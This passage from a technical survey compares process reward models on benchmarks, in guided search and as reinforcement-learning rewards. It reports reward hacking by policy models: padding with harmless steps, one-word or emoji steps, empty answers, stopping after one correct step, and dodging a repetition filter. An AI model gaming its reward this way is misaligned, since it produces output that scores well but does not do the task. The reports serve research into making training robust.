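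A verifier can score whether a step is correct or how likely it is to lead to a solution. The choice hardly matters for an easy equation, but it can decide the result on a hard problem. Suppose two next steps are both correct, but the policy model solves the problem in seven of ten attempts from the first and one of ten from the second. A perfect correctness score would be the same for both steps, while a perfect estimate of future success would be higher for the first. Zhang and colleagues make this argument in an appendix. They suggest that estimates of future success suit search particularly well, and that developers could combine the two kinds of score.

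A correctness score might even favour unhelpful steps, since a step that only restates the problem is hard to get wrong. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents PathFinder, a PRM that partly addresses this. It first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then uses those predictions to produce the score that guides the search. The training data for that score labels PRM800K's neutral steps, which are correct but unhelpful, as negative.

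It is hard to estimate whether a solution will succeed when most of it is unwritten. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that a PRM's scores correlated less well with eventual success the further a step was from the end of the solution. Search therefore uses the least reliable scores for its early choices, which affect everything after them.

### Studies with both kinds of result

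Three papers give ProcessBench scores and guided-search accuracies for several of the same PRMs. The last column of the table shows how much search improved on a single unguided answer, from the least helpful PRM to the most helpful.

| Source | Policy model | Search | Problems | PRMs and their F1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Greedy, 8 candidates per step | Seven test sets | 3 PRMs, 42.1 to 78.3 | 4.8 to 9.2 |
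| Pala and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Greedy, 8 candidates per step | Six test sets | 11 PRMs, 26.6 to 73.5 | −0.6 to 7.3 |
| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | Qwen3-1.7B | 4 beams, 8 candidates for each | MATH-500 and Gaokao | 7 PRMs, 2.1 to 70.5 | −6.0 to 12.8 (MATH-500) |

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) also tests beam search, using a PRM that writes out its reasoning before judging a step. The test uses only 100 MATH-500 problems, so an accuracy of around 65% has a standard error of nearly five points, and only large differences between PRMs would be clear. Because search is slow, the beam search test uses the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as its policy model. Best-of-N selection on the same problems uses Qwen-2.5-14B, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

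### Greedy search

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the three PRMs rank in the same order by F1 and by average score with search. Skywork-PRM-7B averages 62.2% with search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 63.5% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B 66.6%. However, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's F1 is 31 points higher than Skywork's, while its search score is only 1.3 points higher. That lead comes entirely from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and on the other six test sets both 7B PRMs average 62.5%.

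Simpler methods did about as well as search. Majority voting over eight answers reached 62.5%, and an ORM choosing among eight finished answers reached 66.5%, almost the same as search with the 72-billion-parameter PRM.

Pala and colleagues list the most PRMs, with scores on both benchmarks. A single answer from the policy model is right 41.0% of the time, and a majority vote over eight answers is right 48.0% of the time.

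| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | PRMScore | Search accuracy | Gain over one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 46.8 | 5.8 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 | 7.3 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B-PRM800K | 65.2 | 65.0 | 46.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 | 43.8 | 2.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 36.2 | 44.9 | 3.9 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 41.0 | 60.0 | 40.4 | −0.6 |
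| Math-PSA-7B | 40.3 | 52.3 | 44.5 | 3.5 |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 38.4 | 52.0 | 43.2 | 2.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 | 42.8 | 1.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 54.4 | 42.9 | 1.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 54.2 | 43.0 | 2.0 |

The three PRMs with the highest F1 are also the three best at search. Among the rest, the F1 and search rankings match less closely. ReasonEval-7B comes last in search despite a mid-range F1, and Skywork's PRM does better in search than the one trained on PRM800K, whose F1 is 14 points higher.

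PathFinder's first place is doubtful because it depends on College Math. Without College Math, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B leads PathFinder-PRM-7B by 48.3% to 46.9%. The two PathFinder models score 55.0% on College Math, while the other PRMs score between 35.5% and 41.0%. Even a perfect choice among eight unguided answers would reach only 47.5%. Pala and colleagues copied the other PRMs' search results from an earlier paper, so the two teams may have used different samples of problems or different answer checks.

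The nine copied results are more comparable with one another. Their rank correlation with ProcessBench F1 is 0.62, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.9. Their correlation with PRMScore is −0.02 using Skywork's older score of 36.2, but 0.45 using its revised score of 65.1. Whether PRMBench appears to predict search accuracy therefore depends largely on the threshold used for this one PRM.

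Pala and colleagues also tested versions of PathFinder with parts of the design removed. When the model no longer distinguished between the two kinds of error, F1 fell from 69.5 to 67.0 and search accuracy from 48.3% to 45.4%. They take this as evidence that identifying the type of error leads to better solutions. But almost all of the drop in search accuracy came from two small test sets, where the simpler version solved two fewer of the 30 AIME problems and four fewer of the 40 AMC problems. On MATH, the simpler version did slightly better than the full model.

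### Beam search with step labels and outcome labels

The PRMs in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* rank very differently on ProcessBench and in search. All of them except Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B started from Qwen3-4B. The "Supervised PRM" was trained on step labels, while the "OVM" (outcome-supervised value model) was trained to predict from each step whether the final answer would be right. RSP, the paper's own PRM, was trained on both step and outcome labels, as were three of the others.

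| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Search, MATH-500 | Search, Gaokao | Best-of-N, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.5 | 74.0 | 55.6 | 79.9 |
| RSP | 65.8 | 78.6 | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Joint-Supervised PRM | 61.5 | 75.4 | 63.2 | 78.8 |
| Supervised PRM | 56.6 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 76.0 |
| CRM with outcome labels | 46.3 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 78.6 |
| OVM | 37.6 | 75.2 | 64.8 | 77.9 |
| Pseudo-Label PRM | 2.1 | 64.4 | 49.9 | 65.8 |

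The OVM's F1 is 19 points lower than the Supervised PRM's, but its search accuracy is 15 points higher on MATH-500 and 11.5 points higher on Gaokao. Across the seven PRMs, the rank correlation between F1 and average search accuracy is only 0.36.

The Supervised PRM also helped with selection but hurt search. The policy model solves 65.8% of MATH-500 problems with a single answer. When the Supervised PRM chose among finished solutions, accuracy rose to 76.0%, averaged over 8 to 128 candidates. When it guided the search, accuracy fell to 59.8%. The PRM could pick out good solutions once they were complete, but it evidently steered the policy model away from many of them during search.

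These results fit the argument that search needs an estimate of future success, but they don't prove it. The step labels came from GPT-4's solutions in PRM800K and the outcome labels from a separate collection, AceMath-RM, so the OVM may have done better because its training solutions were more useful for judging Qwen3's work. The Monte Carlo PRMs in Pala and colleagues' comparison also estimate future success, yet Math-Shepherd's PRM and the two RLHFlow models were among the weakest in search.

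The RSP ablations are more controlled because every version uses the same base model. Training on outcome labels alone lowered average search accuracy from 72.2% to 69.5%, while training on step labels alone lowered it to 59.7%. Using only step labels hurt best-of-N selection much less, with a loss of 2.4 points.

Another version couldn't recognise that a later step had repaired an earlier mistake. It lost 3.3 points in search but only 1.3 on ProcessBench, where the steps after the first error don't count. Across the seven versions of RSP, F1 has a rank correlation of 0.61 with search accuracy, compared with 0.23 for best-of-N selection.

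### Why a wider search can do worse

Trying more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also gives the PRM more chances to score a bad step highest. Suppose a greedy search needs ten steps, the policy model gets 30% of its candidate steps wrong, and the PRM scores 2% of those wrong steps above every correct one. If candidates are independent and later steps never repair a mistake, the number of candidates has the following effect.

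| Candidates per step | Chance of choosing a wrong step in each round | Chance that all ten steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 3% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 73% |
| 8 | 4.7% | 62% |
| 16 | 9.2% | 38% |

A PRM that caught the other 98% of wrong steps and passed every correct one would have a ProcessBench F1 of about 99. Most of the wide searches would still fail, because the search selects the wrong steps that the PRM accepts. ProcessBench's solutions don't reflect this selection, because the policy models generated them without guidance from a PRM.

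*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses this problem formally and shows how the risk depends on the width and depth of the search, among other factors. It proposes treating PRM scores as uncertain and keeping partial solutions that would still be competitive if the scores were somewhat wrong. This method improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average without retraining the PRM and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

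*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared searches with 4, 8 and 12 candidates for each of four beams. Accuracy was higher with 12 candidates than with 4 in 21 of 26 combinations of PRM and test set, but the benefit of a wider search depended on the PRM. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 79.8% with RSP's larger version, but fell from 67.4% to 64.6% and then 64.0% with a smaller version of the Joint-Supervised PRM, built on Qwen3-1.7B. On Gaokao, accuracy with the Pseudo-Label PRM built on Qwen3-4B fell from 56.4% to 49.9% and then recovered to 53.4%.

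More often, guided search improves with a larger budget but loses its lead over unguided sampling. In one experiment in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), PRM-guided search began more than 20% ahead of repeated sampling, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew. In another, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. Guided search fell further behind repeated sampling on harder problems.

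The results of guided search also depend on the policy model. Gadetsky and colleagues used their unsupervised PRM to guide several independent beam searches on each problem. On average over three test sets, this beat majority voting by 6.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and by 4.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and it also beat best-of-N selection for both. The method's performance deteriorated with larger policy models. One possible cause is that their text was unfamiliar to the PRM, which was trained on GPT-4's solutions from PRM800K, but many other things also change with the size of a policy model. The experiment used only this PRM to guide the searches, so it can't show whether one with a higher F1 would have worked better with the larger models.

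Studies disagree about whether search is better than selection. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* found that none of its search methods outperformed best-of-N, although they generated much more text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, recommend best-of-N when computation is limited but found Monte Carlo tree search most effective when computation is plentiful. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly returns to promising branches, continues them, and uses the results to update its estimate of each branch. A gain from search can therefore depend on the search method and the compute budget as much as on the PRM.

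### The missing experiment

None of these papers was designed to test whether ProcessBench or PRMBench scores predict gains from search. Most compare a new PRM with older ones that differ from it in base model, training data and type of label. These comparisons can show that a PRM works well with a particular policy model, but not how much of its success comes from locating errors more accurately. Tests that remove parts of a PRM come closer to measuring this, though each removal changes more than the benchmark score.

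To test directly whether F1 predicts search accuracy, researchers could train several PRMs from one base model on the same solutions, corrupting a different share of the step labels for each so that their F1 scores vary. Each PRM would then guide the same policy models, with the same search budget, on problems that appear in neither benchmark. Researchers could also stop solutions partway, sample several next steps, and have the policy model finish the solution many times from each one. Comparing the success rates with each PRM's scores would show how well it ranks the next steps, and whether that ability predicts search accuracy better than F1 does.

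## Experiments in which step scores become rewards for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's scores to change the policy model, whereas best-of-N selection and guided search leave it unchanged. The policy model gradually learns to write whatever scores highly, which may be sound reasoning or text that the verifier overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when rewards rise but the policy gets no better at the task.

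### How step scores enter training

Most of the recent experiments repeat this cycle:

1. The policy model writes several solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. The PRM scores every step, and these scores become rewards. A correct final answer may earn a further reward.
3. A formula turns the rewards into a return for each step, which measures how well the solution went from that step on.
4. The training algorithm compares the return with a baseline, such as the average for other solutions to the same problem. The difference is the step's advantage.
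5. The algorithm makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the original model.

The usual return adds up the rewards from step t to the end of the solution:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the minimum step score instead. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and any later steps get zero.

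The next table compares the two rules on the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, with γ = 1. It gives the return of the first step, a return that covers the whole solution. The harmless steps might restate the equation or repeat a finished calculation.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.98, 0.97, 0.05, 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.05 |
| Wrong, plus five harmless steps | The same four, then 0.95 five times | 6.95 | 0.05 |
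| Correct | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.97 | 3.88 | 0.96 |
| Correct first step, then nothing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, the padded wrong solution gets a far higher reward than the correct one. Using the minimum instead removes the benefit of padding, and the correct solution gets a higher reward than both wrong ones. But under the minimum, a policy that writes one correct step and stops gets a slightly higher reward than one that solves the equation, because further steps can lower the minimum but never raise it.

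### Why a fixed benchmark misses this

ProcessBench and PRMBench test a verifier on fixed solutions. During reinforcement learning, each update makes the policy more likely to write the kinds of steps the PRM scores highly, so the PRM may soon be scoring text unlike anything in the benchmarks.

Training also produces many more solutions than a benchmark contains. One of Cheng and colleagues' 500-step runs generates 64 × 8 × 500 = 256,000, while ProcessBench has 3,400. If one solution in 10,000 contained a pattern that the PRM badly overrates, a benchmark the size of ProcessBench would have only a 29% chance of including an example. The training run would produce about 26 examples even if the policy never changed, and the high reward for each one would make the pattern more common.

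Some exploits wouldn't lower a benchmark score. The step in the last row of the table is correct, so the PRM's high score for it is justified. Neither benchmark checks whether a solution is finished, so a PRM with a perfect ProcessBench F1 could reward the same behaviour. ProcessBench also doesn't penalise a PRM for giving high scores to harmless padding, and PRMs miss most of the redundant steps in PRMBench.

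### Process and outcome feedback on GSM8K

An early experiment by Uesato and colleagues had more encouraging results. They used expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that selects the best samples, fine-tunes the policy on them and repeats. They selected samples in three ways:

- Final-answer training kept solutions with the right answer.
- ORM training kept the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions.
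- PRM training built each solution one step at a time, keeping the highest-scoring of 96 candidates for the next step.

Some policies started from a model prompted with only five worked examples, and others from a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's worked solutions. The reasoning error in the table is the share of solutions with correct final answers that have at least one wrong step.

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Choice among 96 test samples | Wrong final answers (%) | Reasoning errors (%) |
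|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | None | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Prompted | Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Fine-tuned | Final answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Prompted | Final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Prompted | ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned | None | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned | ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuned | PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

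The prompted model trained on final answers got about as many answers right as the model fine-tuned on worked solutions, but its reasoning was faulty more often. Replacing the final-answer check with an ORM cut the rate of reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the ORM's behaviour on GSM8K, where its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

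The PRM helped mostly by selecting among samples. When it chose among samples from the fine-tuned model, the reasoning error rate was 3.5%. Also training the model with the PRM did not improve this rate, which was then 3.8%. For single greedy answers, PRM training reduced wrong final answers from 41.1% to 34.4%, which was barely better than final-answer training (35.0%) and worse than ORM training (31.2%).

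The reasoning-error figures are rough. Annotators checked 200 solutions per model, and the 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators flagged it, or rise to 31.7% if one annotator's flag were enough.

Reward hacking did not affect these results, possibly because the method never added up step scores. The method used the PRM only to compare candidates for the same step, solutions had at most 15 steps, and training lasted at most five rounds.

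### Summed step scores on MATH

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added the step scores together in the reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. A correct final answer earned 5 points and each step earned its PRM score, so six harmless steps scoring 0.95 each earned more than a correct answer did.

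The policy learned this quickly. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9. It eventually wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. The PRM scored these steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but even a low positive score adds to a sum, and the solution's total return was 146.42.

Every reward in the next table except the first row includes the reward for a correct final answer.

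| Added reward | MATH accuracy, greedy (%) | MATH accuracy, sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| None | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| ORM score | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Sum of PRM scores, after one epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Normalised PRM scores, after two epochs | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Normalised PRM scores, after five epochs | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| PRM scores with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| PRM scores with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
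| PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Clip and Delta are Gao and colleagues' two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

r′ = min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a harmless step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, while the wrong step that scores 0.05 gets −0.85. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, and drops the reward for the last step. When the algorithm adds these differences, the intermediate scores cancel, so a step's return contains only its own score and the reward for the final answer, and writing more steps can't increase it. Penalising or normalising for length worked less well, because in artificial tests both could still favour repetitive solutions.

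The remedies prevented the collapse but improved little on final-answer training. Their best greedy score is 0.9 points higher, and the standard error of a single score is about 0.65 points if the test used all 5,000 MATH problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which started out much stronger, the full method raised greedy accuracy only from 83.30% to 83.38%.

Gao and colleagues published before ProcessBench and PRMBench existed, and the PRM has no score on either.

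### DeepSeek's decision to train without a PRM

DeepSeek avoided the problem by not using learned reward models for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rewards came entirely from rules. In mathematics, a program checked the final answer to determine one reward, and a second reward of equal weight encouraged the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

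The researchers rejected both ORMs and PRMs for this task because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy would also have used a lot of computation and complicated the process. They had a similar problem with the reward models they used for general helpfulness, so they used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in a later training stage.

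DeepSeek also tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from its report, lists two further reasons for abandoning them: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge. Both problems also affect the benchmarks, as the experts' disagreements over ProcessBench labels show.

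DeepSeek's success shows that large gains don't require a PRM when a program can check the answers, but it leaves open whether a better PRM, or a different way of combining its scores, would have helped.

### The minimum in practice

Cheng and colleagues responded with PURE, the method that uses the minimum. They trained their own PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it has a ProcessBench F1 of 57.5 and a PRMScore of just over 65. They call the F1 state of the art because it exceeds the 56.5 in the original ProcessBench paper, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had already reached 73.5.

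In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum. It multiplies each reward by a weight that is largest for the lowest reward, and then adds up the results as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With PURE's setting of T = 0.1, the wrong solution to the equation earns about 0.08 instead of exactly 0.05, and five harmless steps add less than 0.001.

A solution from training, to a problem about rotating a complex number, shows how the rules differ. Three planning steps came first, followed by six steps that carried out the plan, several of which the PRM scored below zero. With the sum, the planning steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps had negative ones. The policy would learn to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, all nine advantages were negative, and the largest reduction fell on the first step that the PRM considered wrong.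 (The printed answer, 6 − 5i, is correct, so the PRM may have raised false alarms here.)

Training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy's average over five mathematics tests was about 30, down from 39.5 at the start. Training with the minimum remained stable for more than 200 steps. The next table gives the averages for the best saved version of each policy. Training on both rewards used final answers for only a tenth of the problems.

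| Policy model | Before training | Final answers only | PRM only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Policies trained with the PRM alone did about as well as those trained with final answers alone, and they needed only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The five-point advantage of using both rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less certain because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 problems. The policy trained with both rewards solved nine more of these than the one trained with final answers alone. On the other four tests, the averages are 46.0 with both rewards, 45.4 with the PRM alone and 45.3 with final answers alone.

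The PRM may also have scored steps more accurately here than it would on new problems. The policies trained on about 8,000 MATH problems, and PRM800K covers nearly all of MATH, so the PRM's training data probably included labelled solutions to most of them.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, credits the minimum with suppressing reward hacking, but in Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, every run that relied only on the PRM eventually failed. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM rewards rose at step 270 while the number of correct answers fell sharply, because the policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's design, which scores each step without information about whether more steps follow.

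Changing to a baseline that penalised solutions with many steps caused another failure. The policy put all its reasoning into one very long step, so the PRM could no longer judge the parts separately.

Checking final answers didn't always prevent collapse either. In a run that used both rewards but gave double weight to the PRM reward, the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates. Using a filter to withhold reward from repetitive solutions helped little, because the policy began producing kinds of repetition that the filter couldn't detect.

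### Human labels against unsupervised labels

Cheng and colleagues used only one PRM, so their experiments can't show whether a better one would resist hacking for longer. Gadetsky and colleagues used the same training method to compare two PRMs. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used PRM800K's solutions, but only the supervised one used the human labels. They ran each combination of policy and reward three times.

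The PRM with human labels was much easier to exploit than the unsupervised PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to hack it within 50 updates, too early for any useful result, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took several hundred. With the unsupervised PRM, both policies completed all 532 updates without signs of hacking.

Qwen2.5-7B hacked both PRMs. With the supervised PRM, it began to produce empty or nearly empty responses after about 30 updates. With the unsupervised PRM, it began after about 100 updates to write a sensible first step and then stop. For |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that the absolute value gives two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, but solved neither. The PRM gave this step a reward of 0.99, which is correct as a judgement of the step.

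To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by the supervised method on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The policy no longer produced empty responses, but it hacked this PRM by writing a complete solution as a single step. This suggests that the type of hacking depends more on the labels than on the training method.

Adding final-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems was also less reliable than Cheng and colleagues had found. It didn't prevent reward hacking in the runs with the supervised PRM, and hacking began even earlier for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

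### Whether a higher benchmark score gave a larger gain

The unsupervised PRM has an average ProcessBench F1 of about 48, but Gadetsky and colleagues don't report one for the supervised PRM. The supervised PRM probably scores higher, since the Qwen team trained a smaller model on the same human labels and it reached 56.5. If so, the unsupervised PRM was the better reward despite its lower F1.

Cheng and colleagues' PRM does have a published F1, and both teams trained the same three policies. The table gives the average gain across MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench from training on PRM scores alone, compared with each team's own final-answer training.

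| Policy model | Cheng and colleagues' PRM, F1 57.5 | Unsupervised PRM, F1 about 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.0 | 4.1 |

The PRM with the higher F1 gave the larger gain for two policies and the smaller gain for the third. Even this mixed result is doubtful, because the two papers' baselines and methods differ. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 46.0 after final-answer training in one paper and 43.2 in the other, and this 2.8-point difference could account for most of the 4.1-point gain. Cheng and colleagues also used a lower learning rate for the PRM runs and reported the best saved policy, while Gadetsky and colleagues reported the last one saved before any reward hacking.

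*Reward Under Attack* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a PRM's ProcessBench score predicts how well it works as a reward. It trains one policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with either Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, which scores 36.4 on ProcessBench, or Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.5. But the two PRMs also differ in size and training data, and the experiment measures accuracy on AIME 2024, which is also the source of its training problems.

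None of these studies varies a PRM's benchmark score while keeping everything else fixed. Their tests are also close to the training material. Gao and colleagues test on MATH and GSM8K, while the other two teams train on MATH and include MATH-500 in their tests. Since the Qwen2.5 base models had memorised much of MATH-500, a higher score on it is weak evidence that training with the PRM improved the model's reasoning.

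### Right answers and sound reasoning

Zheng and colleagues objected to final-answer training because it gives full reward to flawed solutions with correct answers. If PRM rewards mainly improve the reasoning behind correct answers, much of the benefit will not show up in final-answer accuracy.

Of the teams discussed here, only Uesato and colleagues measured this benefit, and they used grade-school problems, where flawed solutions with correct answers are least common. Final-answer training raised their fine-tuned model's rate of reasoning errors from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Gao, Cheng, Gadetsky and their colleagues compare rewards by final-answer accuracy. To test Zheng and colleagues' objection on harder problems, annotators would need to check the reasoning in correct-answer solutions that policies write after each kind of training.

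Step rewards don't have to come from a PRM. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, calculate them from the current policy's own solutions. The policy writes some solutions, branches off at the points where it was least certain, and completes each branch. The value V of a step is the share of its branches that reach the right answer, and its basic reward is

R = (V − average value for the problem) + (V − value of the previous step)

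For example, if 50% of all solutions succeed, 60% of those that continue from the previous step succeed, and 90% of those that continue from this step succeed, the reward is (0.9 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.7. This is Monte Carlo labelling with fresh completions at every update, so the policy has no fixed PRM to exploit.

With a policy based on Qwen2.5-14B, TreeRL averaged 44.5 over six mathematics and coding tests, compared with 41.6 for ordinary final-answer training. Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed (81.7% against 81.6%), while accuracy on 500 Omni-MATH problems rose from 32.7% to 36.7%. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but TreeRL used more computation for its updates because it trained on 480 solutions at a time instead of 256. Like other Monte Carlo labels, its rewards can favour wrong steps from which the policy usually recovers.
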